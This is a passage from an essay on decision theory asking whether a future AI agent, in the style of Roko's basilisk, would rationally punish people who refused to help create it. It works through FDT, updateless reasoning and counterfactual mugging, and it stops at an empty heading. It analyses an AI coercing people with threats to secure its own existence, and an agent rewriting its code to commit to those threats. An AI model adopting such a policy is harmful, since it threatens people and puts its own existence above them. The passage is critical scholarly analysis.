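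Roko's agent would have less to gain from making an example of people, because it wanted them to help create it, and once it exists nobody can refuse to do that. It might want people to obey it in other matters, but they would most want to know what happens to somebody who disobeys the agent's own orders. It could show them by punishing the first person who did so. Punishing a donor for a choice he made before the agent could give orders would show them less, and would be worth doing only if people thought his refusal was much like one they were considering themselves.

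The agent might instead enjoy punishing people. Kavka describes a "vengeful agent", who wants wrongdoers to suffer however much this harms others. If Bob got $500 worth of satisfaction from burning a refuser's cabin, burning it would leave him $300 better off instead of $200 worse off. He would burn the cabin if Alice refused, and Alice would work this out by solving the game backwards, so she would pay. In Schelling's terms, Bob is giving a warning rather than making a threat, and he doesn't need to commit to burning the cabin in advance.

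MacIntosh thinks that rational governments should become vengeful in this way. He argues that if a preference for retaliating would deter an attack, it is rational to acquire that preference and then to act on it. But the government has to acquire it before the attack. An agent that does not exist cannot choose its preferences, so they will come from its builders or from some accident in how they made it. Deliberately building in a desire to punish refusers is just another way of installing the punishment. If the desire arises by accident, there is no particular reason to expect it to be directed at people who refused to help. Bob might like burning cabins in general. Alice would then lose hers whether or not she paid, so she would do better to keep the $1,000.

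Even an agent that really wants revenge can punish the wrong people. Lewis argued that most victims of American nuclear retaliation would be people in the Soviet bloc who had no say in the attack and were themselves victims of the government that ordered it. Similarly, an agent with a grudge against everyone who was alive before its creation might punish the donors along with everybody else, so even a well-founded fear of it would give them no reason to donate.

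The remaining suggestion is that an agent that starts out following CDT might decide to stop. Suppose Bob begins running on 1 January and can rewrite his own code. From 2 January, other cabin owners will read it before they decide whether to pay him. They will refuse if they find that he will never burn a cabin at a loss, but they will pay if he has rewritten the code so that he *will* burn refusers' cabins even at a loss. Since rewriting it would cause them to pay, an agent following CDT would do it. Some forum users have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent agent would therefore also come to carry out threats against people in its past.

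That doesn't follow, because Alice read the code in December. Nothing Bob writes in January can change what she read or whether she paid. A rule requiring him to burn her cabin would cost him $200 and gain him nothing, so he will write one that applies only to people who read his code on or after 2 January and then refuse to pay. In December, Alice can foresee both that he will rewrite himself and that the new rule won't apply to her. For the same reason, a follower of CDT who expected to face Newcomb's problem many times might change himself so that he takes only the opaque box if the predictor examines him after the change, but still takes both if she examined him before it.

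Bob might read about timeless decision theory in January and realise that a program following it from the start could have got Alice's money. But he would use his current reasoning to decide whether to switch, and by that reasoning it is too late to get the money. He would burn her cabin on these grounds only if he had reasoned differently from the start, for instance as an updateless agent, which would still follow the policy that looked best before she refused.

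## Should an agent that exists reason as if its existence were still open?

The argument that Roko's agent would leave refusers alone assumes that the agent considers only what its choice can still change, as does solving the game by backward induction. An updateless agent would instead follow the policy that looked best by its prior, under which it might never have existed. If a policy of punishing refusers made its creation more likely, the agent could have reason to follow that policy even though punishing people no longer helps it.

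Let *a* be the probability, by the agent's prior, that it comes to exist if its policy is to leave refusers alone, and *b* the probability if its policy is to punish them. Let *V* be the value it puts on existing and *k* the cost of punishing, and count non-existence as zero. Before anyone has decided whether to help, the policy of punishing is worth *b*(*V* − *k*) and the policy of leaving refusers alone is worth *aV*. Punishing is the better policy if

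*b*(*V* − *k*) > *aV*.

Dividing both sides by *bV* and rearranging gives

*k*/*V* < 1 − *a*/*b*.

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of existing without the threat and a 12% chance with it. It values existing at 100 and would lose 5 by carrying out the punishment.

| Policy | Value by the prior | Value once the agent exists |
|---|---|---|
| Punish refusers | 0.12 × 95 = 11.4 | 95 |
| Leave them alone | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 100 |

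With these chances, the agent would accept any loss below about 16.7. If the loss stays at 5, the threat only has to raise the agent's chance of existing from 10% to a little over 10.5%.

If the threat never deters anyone from creating the agent, 1 − *a*/*b* is the chance that an existing agent with the policy of punishing owes its existence to the threat. Suppose such an agent exists in 12 of 100 equally likely histories, and would have existed in ten of those without the threat. It exists because of the threat in the other two, so the chance is two in twelve, or one-sixth. The policy is worthwhile if the agent loses a smaller share of *V* than that by punishing. An agent that people would probably have built anyway has less to gain from the threat. If *a* is 90%, even a threat that made its creation certain would justify a loss of no more than 10.

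Unlike Ann's threat to her neighbour, a threat to many people can succeed with some and fail with others. Enough donors may give in for the agent to exist, while others refuse and leave it with somebody to punish. On Gauthier's revised theory, it is rational to keep a costly commitment only if one is better off than if one had never made it. Punishing passes this test in two of the 12 histories, where the agent has 95 instead of nothing, but fails in the other ten, where it has 95 instead of 100. The agent may be unable to tell which kind of history it is in.

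### Two transparent boxes

The standard test of this kind of reasoning is the transparent Newcomb problem, in which an agent sees what is in two boxes before deciding whether to take both or leave the one that holds $1,000. The second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, and is otherwise empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 will usually find the million. When the predictor is wrong, this agent finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues put the agent's expected winnings at $990,010. An agent whose policy is to take both boxes usually finds only $1,000, and can expect $11,000 once we include the predictor's rare mistakes. Yet an agent who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and only $1,000,000 by taking one.

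In terms of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the threatener's existing is like seeing the million, and carrying out the punishment at a loss is like leaving the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues also consider a version of FDT whose followers take account of what they have seen. These followers take both boxes, even though they treat their choice and the prediction as outputs of the same procedure. So Bob the program would need both to choose as if he were fixing Alice's prediction and to keep to the policy that looked best before he read in the bank record that she had refused.

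Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a follower of FDT reasons when she can see the million. If she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which her procedure takes both boxes on seeing a million. In that world the predictor has probably left the second box empty, so she would not be seeing a million. She prefers the world in which her procedure takes one box, so she takes one.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks strange, and offer three arguments for it. First, followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to take one box if warned about the problem in time, so it should also be rational to act as if they had done so. Second, a follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, because he would take one box if he couldn't see the money, and the predictor would expect him to. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a bad sign if a theory makes people pay to avoid information.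 The third argument, which they say gives the other two their force, is that followers of FDT end up richer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1 million. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, just as leaving the $1,000 gains nothing for someone who can see the million. Yet many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent should take both boxes. They suggest that people are responding to how the stories are told, picturing money left in a box in one and a man betraying somebody who saved his life in the other.

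One can just as easily tell the story so that FDT looks worse. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz and a reader worked out a case in which a woman pays a man $20 on Monday for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back, explaining that she had been reading about FDT, worked out that its followers would return the $9, and was so amused that she paid him in full. Otherwise she would have paid him only $10. The policy of returning the money leaves him with $11 and the policy of keeping it leaves him with $10, so a follower of FDT gives her the $9. But he already has the $20, and she can't take any of it. It is much harder to feel that he ought to pay her than that the hitchhiker ought to pay the driver.

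Two of the three arguments are also weaker when the agent's existence is at stake. In the desert, the hitchhiker wanted to live and would gladly have bound himself to pay, so when he pays in the city he does something he once wanted to do. The threatener has no earlier wish of this kind to act on. The argument about information no longer applies either, because an agent that could choose a blindfold would already know that it existed. The remaining argument is that updateless agents do better, and applying it here requires comparing agents that exist with agents that never did.

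### A father who faced the same choice

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. His published comments include a case called Procreation, in which a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, there is a good chance that the man would not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable.

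Suppose a life without children would be worth 100 to him and a life with them 40. He is 70% confident that his father followed FDT in the same situation, and thinks that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. He reasons that if FDT recommends having children, he exists for certain and gets 40. If it recommends having none, he has a 30% chance of existing and getting 100, which is worth 30. He therefore has children. This is the threatener's condition again, with *a* = 0.3, *b* = 1, *V* = 100 and *k* = 60. A man who follows CDT and has the same father has no children and gets 100.

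Schwarz finds this case stranger than others in which followers of FDT give something up. He agrees that when we ask how well a decision theory serves an agent, it makes sense to count the effects of the agent's own dispositions. An engineer who expects her machine to meet many predictors should consider how they will treat it. But the son's disposition played no part in his father's decision to have him. The son treats that decision as relevant to his own only because, when he supposes that FDT gives a different answer, he supposes it gives that answer to everyone who follows it, including his father.

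The threatener has a better case than the son for reasoning as if its existence were still open, at least if people created it because of what they expected it to do. If Bob's future helpers read his code before they pay for his electricity, his disposition affects whether he runs. But if they only guess how some future machine would reason, his disposition doesn't affect their decision, and his position is more like the son's.

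Some defenders of FDT reply that the case is impossible. If the father had children because he reasoned as his son does, then his own existence must have depended on the grandfather's choice, and so on back through the family. One commenter on Schwarz's post argued in 2019 that the first man in the line would have had no such reason to have children. He would have remained childless, and none of his descendants would exist to face the problem. In 2022 another commenter, James, argued that the father's choice must have differed from the son's, because the son's existence depends on the father's choice and the father's own existence did not. Given this difference, the son can no longer treat the two choices as one.

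Schwarz answered James that the son only has reason to *believe* that his father faced the same choice, and may be wrong. This seems to save the example. A son who thinks carefully about his ancestors might become less confident that his father reasoned as he does, and with the figures above he would remain childless if his confidence fell below 60%. But a son who has good evidence about his father and none about his grandfather could reasonably stay above 60%. In any case, the threatener has no such chain of ancestors; its creators were ordinary people who feared punishment.

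Other defenders call the case unfair because the father follows FDT, so only a son who also follows FDT has to treat his existence as depending on his choice. In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, the forum user Heighn proposes a variant called Procreation*, in which the father follows whichever theory the son follows. Families that follow FDT then have children while those that follow CDT die out, so Heighn concludes that FDT wins.

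Suppose there are 100 possible sons who follow FDT and 100 who follow CDT. As before, 70 of each hundred have fathers who faced the same choice as they do, and the other 30 have fathers who would have had them anyway. All 100 followers of FDT exist and have lives worth 40, for a total of 4,000. Only 30 followers of CDT exist, but their lives are worth 100, for a total of 3,000. FDT produces the larger total, but among the sons who exist, every follower of CDT is much better off than every follower of FDT.

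The same is true of the threatener. Over 100 histories, the 12 punishers have more in total than the ten agents that leave refusers alone (1,140 against 1,000), but less each (95 against 100). In the transparent Newcomb problem, people who take both boxes usually leave with $1,000 and can see that a different policy would have made them richer, whereas the 70 sons who don't exist can't regret anything. Heighn's reply makes the comparison fair, but FDT wins only if we count people who never existed as having done badly.

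### Can the agent ignore the fact that it exists?

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 forum post, puts this question to its readers. Each reader is offered two boxes containing $100 each and may take both or only the second, with no other consequences. She also learns that Prometheus, a god who is very good at predicting people, looked through many blueprints for human embryos and created only those he expected to take one box. Should she take both boxes, given that she would get an extra $100 and go on existing?

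A commenter, Aris Katsaris, proposed a harsher version in which Prometheus creates only people who he thinks would choose to mutilate themselves horribly rather than accept a million dollars. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, there may be 10,000 people who mutilate themselves for each one who takes the money. Katsaris said he would still take the money, because he already knew what sort of person he was, and that was the person he was concerned about.

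Heighn defended the opposite answer in a similar case, in which a creator makes only people who she predicts will cut off their own legs. In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 3*, Heighn replies to omnizoid, a critic of FDT, that a person's decision procedure makes this decision more than once, including in the creator's head while she considers whether to create him. If the procedure decides there to keep his legs, Heighn argues, she won't create him. Omnizoid had objected that decision theories are not about what kind of agent one would want to be, but Heighn thinks they are.

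Under the ordinary rules of probability, someone who knows he exists should give his existence a probability of one, whatever he is about to do. An updateless agent can accept this. Bob would bet at any odds that he is running. He also uses the information when he acts, because his policy specifies what to do *if* he exists and finds that Alice refused. But when he compares policies, he gives the histories in which he does not exist the same weight they had in his prior. With the figures above, he still counts the 88 histories out of 100 in which nobody builds a punisher.

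So the updateless agent need not be mistaken about anything, but this doesn't explain why histories he knows did not happen should affect what he does now. Schwarz holds that the circumstances that led to a choice are generally irrelevant to which option is right, and he found no argument against this in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

Another forum user, dxu, defended FDT by questioning whether the agent knows that it exists. According to a reader of Schwarz's post, the argument was that the person choosing might be real or might be only a hypothetical person the predictor is considering, and that his decision determines which. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

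Dxu's argument might work if the predictor runs a simulation so detailed that the simulated person has the same experiences as the real one. Such simulations raise separate problems, but a predictor doesn't need one. Alice worked out what Bob would do by reading his code, much as someone can work out what a recipe will produce without cooking it. Her reasoning didn't create a simulated Bob who opened the bank record and wondered whether he was real, so when Bob opens it, he can be sure that he is running.

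The second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box* replaces Prometheus with evolution. People exist because their ancestors had children, so evolution in a sense creates those it "expects" to have children of their own. This seems to imply that somebody who takes one box should have as many children as possible, even if that requires cheating and hurting people. The post describes this conclusion as repugnant and asks readers to refute it.

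One commenter answered that she exists, so her parents did have children, and "Evolution can't take that away from me". Another user replied to a similar argument that the same reasoning would lead to taking both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. An updateless agent cannot use this argument, but it can use another that several commenters gave. Evolution has no model of anyone's reasoning, so deciding to remain childless doesn't make a person any less likely to have been born. One of these commenters compared this to the smoking lesion problem, because the same genes may affect both how people behave and whether they were born. An agent that follows FDT smokes in that problem, and can remain childless here.

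This limits the updateless threatener too. It might find that people were more likely to build a machine in histories where the machines were more ruthless, perhaps because ruthless governments both fund such projects and design cruel machines. At least under FDT, this correlation would give it no reason to punish anyone. For *b* to be higher than *a* in the relevant sense, someone must have helped because he predicted what the threatener would do.

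### Whose prior?

The values of *a* and *b* come from the agent's prior, so the choice of prior matters. If the agent uses the probabilities that a well-informed person would have assigned before any donor had decided whether to help, *a* and *b* might be the 10% and 12% of the example. If it uses the probabilities from the evening before its builders switched it on, when the work was finished and nothing could stop them, both are close to 100%. Then 1 − *a*/*b* is about zero, and no punishment is worth carrying out.

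Updateless reasoning can commit an agent to sparing refusers as firmly as to punishing them, because its prior might include the possibility that the threat would make people angry. Roko himself sided with the people it angered. If a policy of punishing would have lowered the agent's chance of existing from 10% to 8%, then by that prior punishing would be a mistake even if it used no resources. The agent would leave refusers alone even if it would enjoy punishing them, unless the enjoyment was worth more than 25 on a scale where existing is worth 100.

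However, an agent that was very unlikely to exist could have just as much reason to punish as one whose creation was always likely. If *a* is one in a million and *b* is 1.2 in a million, 1 − *a*/*b* is still one-sixth.

The prior that the threatener requires may be one that nobody ever held. It has to include the fact that people might foresee the agent's policy, since otherwise *a* and *b* would be equal, but leave out the fact that they went on to create the agent. It also has to leave out some facts about the donors. If the agent's records show that none of them ever heard of the threat, and the agent takes this into account, *a* and *b* are equal again. A person deciding what she would have wanted to commit to can at least consider what she thought last year, but the agent has no beliefs from before it existed, and it can get different answers by choosing which facts to ignore.

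An agent can't choose its first prior by working out which one is best, because it would already need probabilities to compare them. In practice its first prior comes from its builders, on purpose or by accident. Builders who don't want it to punish anyone for the past could make it updateless only from the moment they switch it on. It would then keep its promises and carry out threats it had made itself, but treat everything before that moment as settled. Bob reached much the same position when he rewrote his own code in January. Builders who choose an earlier prior because they want the agent to punish refusers are themselves the source of the threat.

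Even with a fixed prior, the agent has to work out *a* and *b* by estimating how likely its creation would have been if its decision procedure had given a different answer. If the procedure punishes refusers, supposing that the same procedure spares them is like supposing that a correct sum has a different total. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They think the difficulty is technical, and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be false.

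Schwarz is more pessimistic. Mathematicians accept whatever follows from a supposition, and anything follows from a contradiction. If suppositions about FDT work the same way, then it is true both that the agent would not have existed if its procedure had spared refusers and that it would have. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a follower of FDT could discover what would happen under such a supposition. They find updateless CDT easier to apply, because one could randomly assign different rules to similar agents and watch what happens. This approach would help a threatener whose helpers had read its actual code, since changing the code would have changed what they read, but not one whose helpers had only guessed how it would think.

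Finally, the calculation values non-existence at zero and existence at 100, but the agent may not. *You're in Newcomb's Box* takes the view that the universe is better with its author in it, but recognises that some people who would hate to stop existing would not mind never having existed. For an agent that feels as they do, *V* is zero and it has no reason to spend anything on punishment.

An agent that cares about the world and not about itself should set *V* at the difference its existence makes. Suppose that if people had not created this agent, they would have created another that did 90% as much good. Then its existence adds only 10. A punishment that reduces the good by 5 cancels half of that gain, far more than the one-sixth that the threat could justify. The agent has much reason to punish only if it thinks that the threat made its creation more likely and that nothing nearly as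 good would have taken its place.

Even if all these conditions hold, the agent still has to care about histories other than its own. The same is true of someone who has lost the coin toss in counterfactual mugging. Two agents that both want to save lives can disagree about whether to punish a donor without either making a factual error. Suppose they agree about the prior, what people predicted and the downsides of punishing, and both know that punishing the donor now will save nobody. One wants to save as many lives as it can in the history that actually happened, so it leaves the donor alone. The other wants the policy that saves the most lives on average across all the histories in its prior, so it punishes the donor.

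## Threats from worlds that did not come about

The machine in the earlier example can't hurt anyone, unlike a threatener that exists, because its designers burned the plans when the coin landed tails. It can put pressure on the target only if he is willing to give up something real because of harm that he knows will never happen. The usual argument that he should do so begins with a reward.

### A coin that landed tails

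In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, asking a man for $100. She explains that she tossed a fair coin and is asking because it landed tails. She would have given him $10,000 if it had landed heads, but only if she predicted that he would pay the $100 on tails. Nothing else depends on his answer, and he will never meet her again.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

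½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. But the man hears of the game only after the toss, when paying loses him $100 and gains him nothing. Nesov notes that with some warning he could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if he refused, much like Ann's bet with a third party. Nesov also closes off the thought that a luckier counterpart in another branch gets the money, by supposing that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them. Followers of CDT and EDT keep their $100, while an updateless agent pays.

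A commenter on Nesov's post offered a more ordinary version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a draw for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. A woman is out when the company's van calls, so her neighbour buys her a ticket with his own money, and it loses. Two readers thought that she owed him $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Another replied that she has to go on living next door to him and wants him to do her such favours again. Omega will do no more favours for the man it asks to pay, so its claim on him is weaker than the neighbour's claim on the woman.

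Critics say the calculation assumes what it is supposed to prove. Paying does better on average only if the average includes a result the man knows did not happen, and the dispute is about whether he should care about that result. Defenders answer that people study decision theory to guide their later choices, and at the time they study it both results are still possible. This is a good reason to become someone who pays before any coin is tossed, but a weaker one for a man who had never considered the matter until Omega told him he had lost.

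In a symmetrical version of the game, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the man $10,000 if she predicts that he would also have paid after the other result. If he reasons the same way in both cases, he will gain $9,900 by paying and nothing by refusing. She could instead fine him $10,000 if he would have refused after the other result, in which case payers always lose $100 and refusers always lose $10,000. So a person can lose money by ignoring what he would have done in other circumstances. But these versions involve real money and real fines, so they give the man no reason to pay when the only fine is one he has already escaped.

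### Replacing the reward with a fine

Suppose that instead of offering a reward, the predictor tells the man that if the coin had landed heads, she would have fined him $10,000 for being someone who refuses to pay $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of refusing had an expected value of −$5,000 and a policy of paying had an expected value of −$50. Paying is better by $4,950, as in Nesov's game, and would still be better with any predictor who is right more than 50.5% of the time. The expected values would be the same if the laboratory's machine, which would have existed only on heads, imposed the fine and a clerk collected the $100 on tails.

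However, a man who learned before the toss that he was about to play Nesov's game would be delighted, whereas he would pay up to $50 to avoid this one. He would prefer that the predictor had no reason to play it with him, and his policy may affect whether she has one.

Suppose that fining somebody costs her $500 in legal fees and that the $10,000 goes to the state. Against a man who pays, her scheme brings in $50 on average. Against a man who refuses, it loses her $250 on average, because she collects nothing on tails and has to pay the lawyers on heads. If she predicts his policy *before* deciding whether to set up the scheme, she will set it up for payers and leave refusers alone. The values of his two policies before the toss are then quite different from those he faces if the fine was fixed regardless:

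| His policy | She would have fined refusers regardless | She sets up the fine only if she expects him to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 on tails | −$50 | −$50 |
| Refuse | −$5,000 | $0 |

A target who reasons from the prior should therefore pay in the first case and refuse in the second. The fine is 100 times the payment, so a target who isn't sure which case he is in should pay only if there is more than a 1% chance that she would run the scheme against a known refuser.

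In Nesov's game, the predictor also has nothing to offer people who refuse, but in that game they lose a bargain they would have wanted.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post on how two parties should divide the gains from an agreement, draws a similar distinction between opponents who were serious all along and opponents who, once talks break down, wish they had committed to something else. It proposes basing the division on what each party would do after a breakdown if it wanted only the best remaining outcome for itself, and ignoring anything it would do just to improve its bargaining position.

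By this standard, the man should ask what the predictor would have done on heads if she had been certain that nobody would ever pay. Perhaps she disapproves of people who refuse requests and would have fined them anyway. In Schelling's terms, that is a warning, and refusing would not have prevented the fine. But if she would have dropped the scheme, his refusal would have protected him. He will have no chance to see whether she regrets the scheme, because the coin has landed tails and she will never have to carry it out.

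She may also be unable to tell payers from refusers until she has committed herself, in which case her decision depends on the proportion of each. With these figures, the scheme makes money only if more than five-sixths of the people she approaches would pay, so a refuser she can't identify in advance needs enough others to refuse as well to deter her. A policy of refusing all threats raises larger questions, but it would be a mistake to apply it to fines that somebody would impose anyway.

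Commenters on Nesov's post also imagined a rival predictor, "No-mega", who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. For someone who will meet exactly one of the two, a policy of paying Omega is better only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. They answered that the person being asked to pay has Omega in front of him, but no particular reason to think that anyone is rewarding refusers. That is a fair answer for him, but not for someone who has only imagined a predictor and, like Roko's donors, can imagine its rival just as easily.

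### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Suppose instead that the predictor would have fined refusers only if the ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi were odd. The digit is 8, so she asks for $100. Before a man calculates the digit, a policy of paying may again be worth −$50 to him and a policy of refusing −$5,000. Once he has calculated it, he knows that the fine could never have happened.

In the best argument for paying anyway, a woman must write a program to answer the predictor for her. She cannot calculate the digit, but the program will be able to by the time it runs. She will want it to pay, because as far as she can tell a refusal has a 50% chance of costing her $10,000. When the program runs, it calculates the digit, which shows that no fine was ever possible, and still sends the $100.

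*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a forum post, points out that if the program refuses to pay because the answer is obvious to it, it does something its less capable author would not have wanted. The post tentatively proposes a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the program inherits from people who could not calculate the answers. The program would then leave the digit uncalculated and pay the $100. But if somebody offered it a straightforward bet on the same digit, it would calculate the digit and bet on even.

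A program built like this is easy to exploit. The predictor may have looked up the digit before she devised the scheme. If she chooses only digits she knows are even, she can collect $100 every time and never has to fine anybody. She could not do this with a fair coin. Defenders of the thought experiment specify that she chose the game without regard to the answer, but a real target would have to check that this is true. If he suspects that she picked the digit because it was even, he should not have given "odd" a probability of one half.

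It is also unclear what she would be predicting. If the digit were odd, she would need to know whether the man would have refused after checking that it was even. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that this question has no answer, because anyone who checked would have found that it was odd. The commenter adds that the question makes sense if the man never checks, since the predictor can lie to him.

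But suppose she lies to a model of him, and he is someone who does check the digit. He can adopt a policy of refusing if his calculation agrees with what she says and paying if it doesn't. If the digit were odd, her model of him would catch the lie and pay, so she would not fine him. Since the digit is actually even, he refuses and keeps his $100.

To prevent this, she would also have to change the result of the calculation inside her model. That is easy with a short program that gets the digit from a single routine, because she can replace the routine's output. A man has no such routine to replace, since he might add up the digits in a different way or remember the answer from a book. Nobody has a general method for deciding how much of his mind to alter so that one digit comes out odd.

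The forum post *Karma tests in logical counterfactual simulations* suggests, more extravagantly, that powerful simulators could run worlds in which even mathematics and logic seem different to the inhabitants. A man who believed this could not be sure that the digit was also even outside his own world. But the threatener would then be a real simulator, and the man would have to distrust the arithmetic he used to conclude that he should pay.

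### Reasoning from an impossible supposition

Philosophers call a statement like "If the ten-thousandth digit of pi had been odd, she would have fined him" a counterpossible, because it says what would follow from something impossible. FDT seems to need counterpossibles even when the predictor tosses an ordinary coin, since its followers have to suppose that their own decision procedure, a fixed mathematical function, gives a different output.

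Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents can avoid the problem. He favours CDT, but thinks that critics have made too much of this objection. His solution relies on an ambiguity in the phrase "my decision procedure", which can mean the particular function that somebody has, or whichever function he might have had. Similarly, the number 8 could not have been odd, but the winning number in a raffle could have been, even if 8 won, because another number might have won. If "my decision procedure" is read in the second sense, someone who imagines his procedure refusing to pay is imagining that he has a different procedure, which is possible.

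Kocurek thinks this second sense suits almost everybody, since people don't know exactly how they make decisions. An agent needs the impossible supposition only if it is certain which function it runs and that it would still be running that function if the output were different. A person might become this certain after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is more likely to be, and people began to develop FDT for such agents.

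Choosing the digit of pi by raffle also allows for the tested digit to have been odd. If the laboratory drew the number 10,000 out of a hat, it could have drawn 10,001 instead, and the 10,001st digit is a 5. "The digit they tested might have been odd" is then true in the same way as "the coin might have landed heads". The problem returns if the laboratory would have tested the ten-thousandth digit whatever happened, because that digit could not have been odd.

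For cases like that, Kocurek surveys several ways to make sense of counterpossibles. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and ask which of them are most like ours. Others extend causal models, which are diagrams of what depends on what, to let mathematical facts vary too. Kocurek has helped develop a third approach, on which people who suppose something impossible change what their words mean. Someone could suppose that the digit is odd by letting "pi" stand for a slightly different number.

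Kocurek uses this approach to answer Schwarz's worry about probability. Someone who imagines that it is both raining and not raining seems to have to give each a probability of one, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. Kocurek replies that the word "not" in the supposition is the person's own and may have an unusual meaning there. A theorist describing the person's beliefs can still use "not" in its ordinary sense, and in that sense the probabilities add up to one.

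Kocurek acknowledges that his account is incomplete, because words can be reinterpreted in a vast number of ways and people consider only a few reasonable ones. A forum user asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Long multiplication gives 38, but adding three thirteens still gives 39. Either answer could be right, depending on how much of arithmetic is supposed to change.

The target of a threat also needs to know how the predictor would have filled in the rest of the impossible story, since that determines whether he would have been fined. He may be able to work this out if he has her program, but if he has only imagined her, there is no fact to discover.

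### A middleman who does not know the digit

Even an agent that gives no weight to impossible worlds might pay because of one. Scott Garrabrant's *Transitive negotiations with counterfactual agents*, a short post on the forum site GreaterWrong (20 October 2016), explains how, using a version of Nesov's game with a payment of $1, a reward of $1,000 and a digit of pi.

Eve is an agent who has a proof that the digit is even, and Otto is an agent who has a proof that it is odd. The digit is even, so Otto does not exist, and nobody is simulating him. If he did exist, he would get $1,000 provided the predictor expected Eve to pay $1. He would happily reward her for paying, but Eve knows that he does not exist and so cannot offer her anything.

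A third agent, Mina, hasn't worked out the digit and thinks that Eve and Otto each have a 50% chance of existing. Both of them would know that she exists. Mina could agree to represent Otto for a fee of, say, $400, and offer Eve $5 for sending the predictor $1. They exchange no messages, so each has to work out what the others would accept. Mina's expected profit is half of $400 minus half of $5, or $197.50. Eve makes $4 by doing what Otto would have wanted, although she has dealt only with Mina, whom she knows to be real.

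Mina made a sensible bet and lost. Because the digit is even, she pays Eve $5 and has nobody to collect the $400 from.

The same arrangement works for a threat. Suppose Otto will be fined $10,000 if Eve would refuse to pay $100. Mina might charge him $1,000 to prevent this and offer Eve $150 to pay, leaving Mina with an expected profit of $425. Eve hands over $100 and keeps $50. The threatener's side has got money from somebody who can prove that the fine was impossible, but Eve was never under pressure. Mina bears the loss, and the threat works only because she does not know the digit. If Mina worked it out before paying Eve, she would want to withdraw, so Eve would need some assurance that she couldn't.

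Garrabrant mentions that Mina may be the earlier self of whichever agent turns out to exist. Negotiations might then be easier because all three have the same goals. This resembles the case of the woman and her program and has the same weakness. Mina should ask why there would have been a fine at all. If the threatener would have set up the fine only because she expected someone like Mina to come forward, Mina does better not to come forward.

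### The dispute over counterfactual trade

Mina thinks Otto may be real. In the post *Counterfactual trade* (9 March 2015), owencb suggested that people might also make deals with partners from situations they know to be imaginary. Suppose a woman stops to help an injured cyclist. She can imagine their positions reversed, with her lying in the road and him stopping to help. On owencb's account, she can treat this as a trade with the imagined cyclist. She helps the real cyclist, whom the imagined cyclist cares about, and in return the imagined cyclist helps the injured version of her, whom she cares about.

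He thought that the rule of treating others as you would like to be treated could have come from trades like this, though he did not claim that it had. Such trades might also explain why people feel less obliged to those outside their own community. It is easier to imagine changing places with a neighbour than with someone on another continent, and easier to believe that the neighbour is imagining it too. A commenter, gjm, objected that some reversals hardly make sense. For example, a white slaveowner in the early 19th-century American South could not have changed places with one of his slaves without both becoming completely different people. In owencb's view, people would be less confident of finding a partner in such cases and so would trade less.

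Another commenter, Lumifer, rejected the whole idea, saying that counterfactual partners don't exist and asking "how one can engage in trade with a figment of one's own imagination".

In reply, owencb argued first that the partners may be real. If there is a large multiverse, it contains people very like us in all sorts of situations, and being able to picture a situation easily is some evidence that it occurs somewhere. The second argument was that acting as if one were trading with the partners is a useful rule even if they are not real. The rule is simple enough for people to follow, and when many real people follow it, they all tend to do better.

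Under the first answer, the partners are no longer counterfactual, as Lumifer pointed out. kokotajlod remarked that a deal with a person who really exists in another universe is just ordinary acausal trade. The answer also would not apply to a threat like Nesov's, since he stipulated that the coin falls the same way almost everywhere.

The second answer is more promising for trade. In evand's example, someone who helps a friend without hope of repayment may say that the friend would have done the same for her. Lumifer called that altruism towards a real friend, not trade. Another commenter, Bobertron, thought the description a bit silly but coherent. When the helper gets into trouble herself, her actual friend will probably be enough like the imagined one to help her.

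A rule of paying imaginary threateners has no such benefit. The people who follow it don't help one another or spare anyone a real fine. They only make themselves targets for anyone who can tell a story about a coin. One commenter on Nesov's post tried this by posing as Omega and announcing that the coin had come up tails. The commenter asked every reader for $100, and another replied, "I don't believe you."

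## What the target would have to know

A reader who believed the commenter posing as Omega would have sent $100, although there was no coin, predictor or prize. To collect the money, the commenter needed only a reader who could not tell whether the story was true. Likewise, a threatener does best if people believe it will punish them and it never has to carry out the punishment.

Suppose a woman wants to keep burglars out of her house. She can buy a guard dog, which costs $1,000 a year to feed, or a $10 sign that warns of one. If burglars avoid every house with a sign, she will buy only the sign. She has a reason to buy the dog only if some burglars listen for barking before they climb the fence.

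### A threat that works without a punishment

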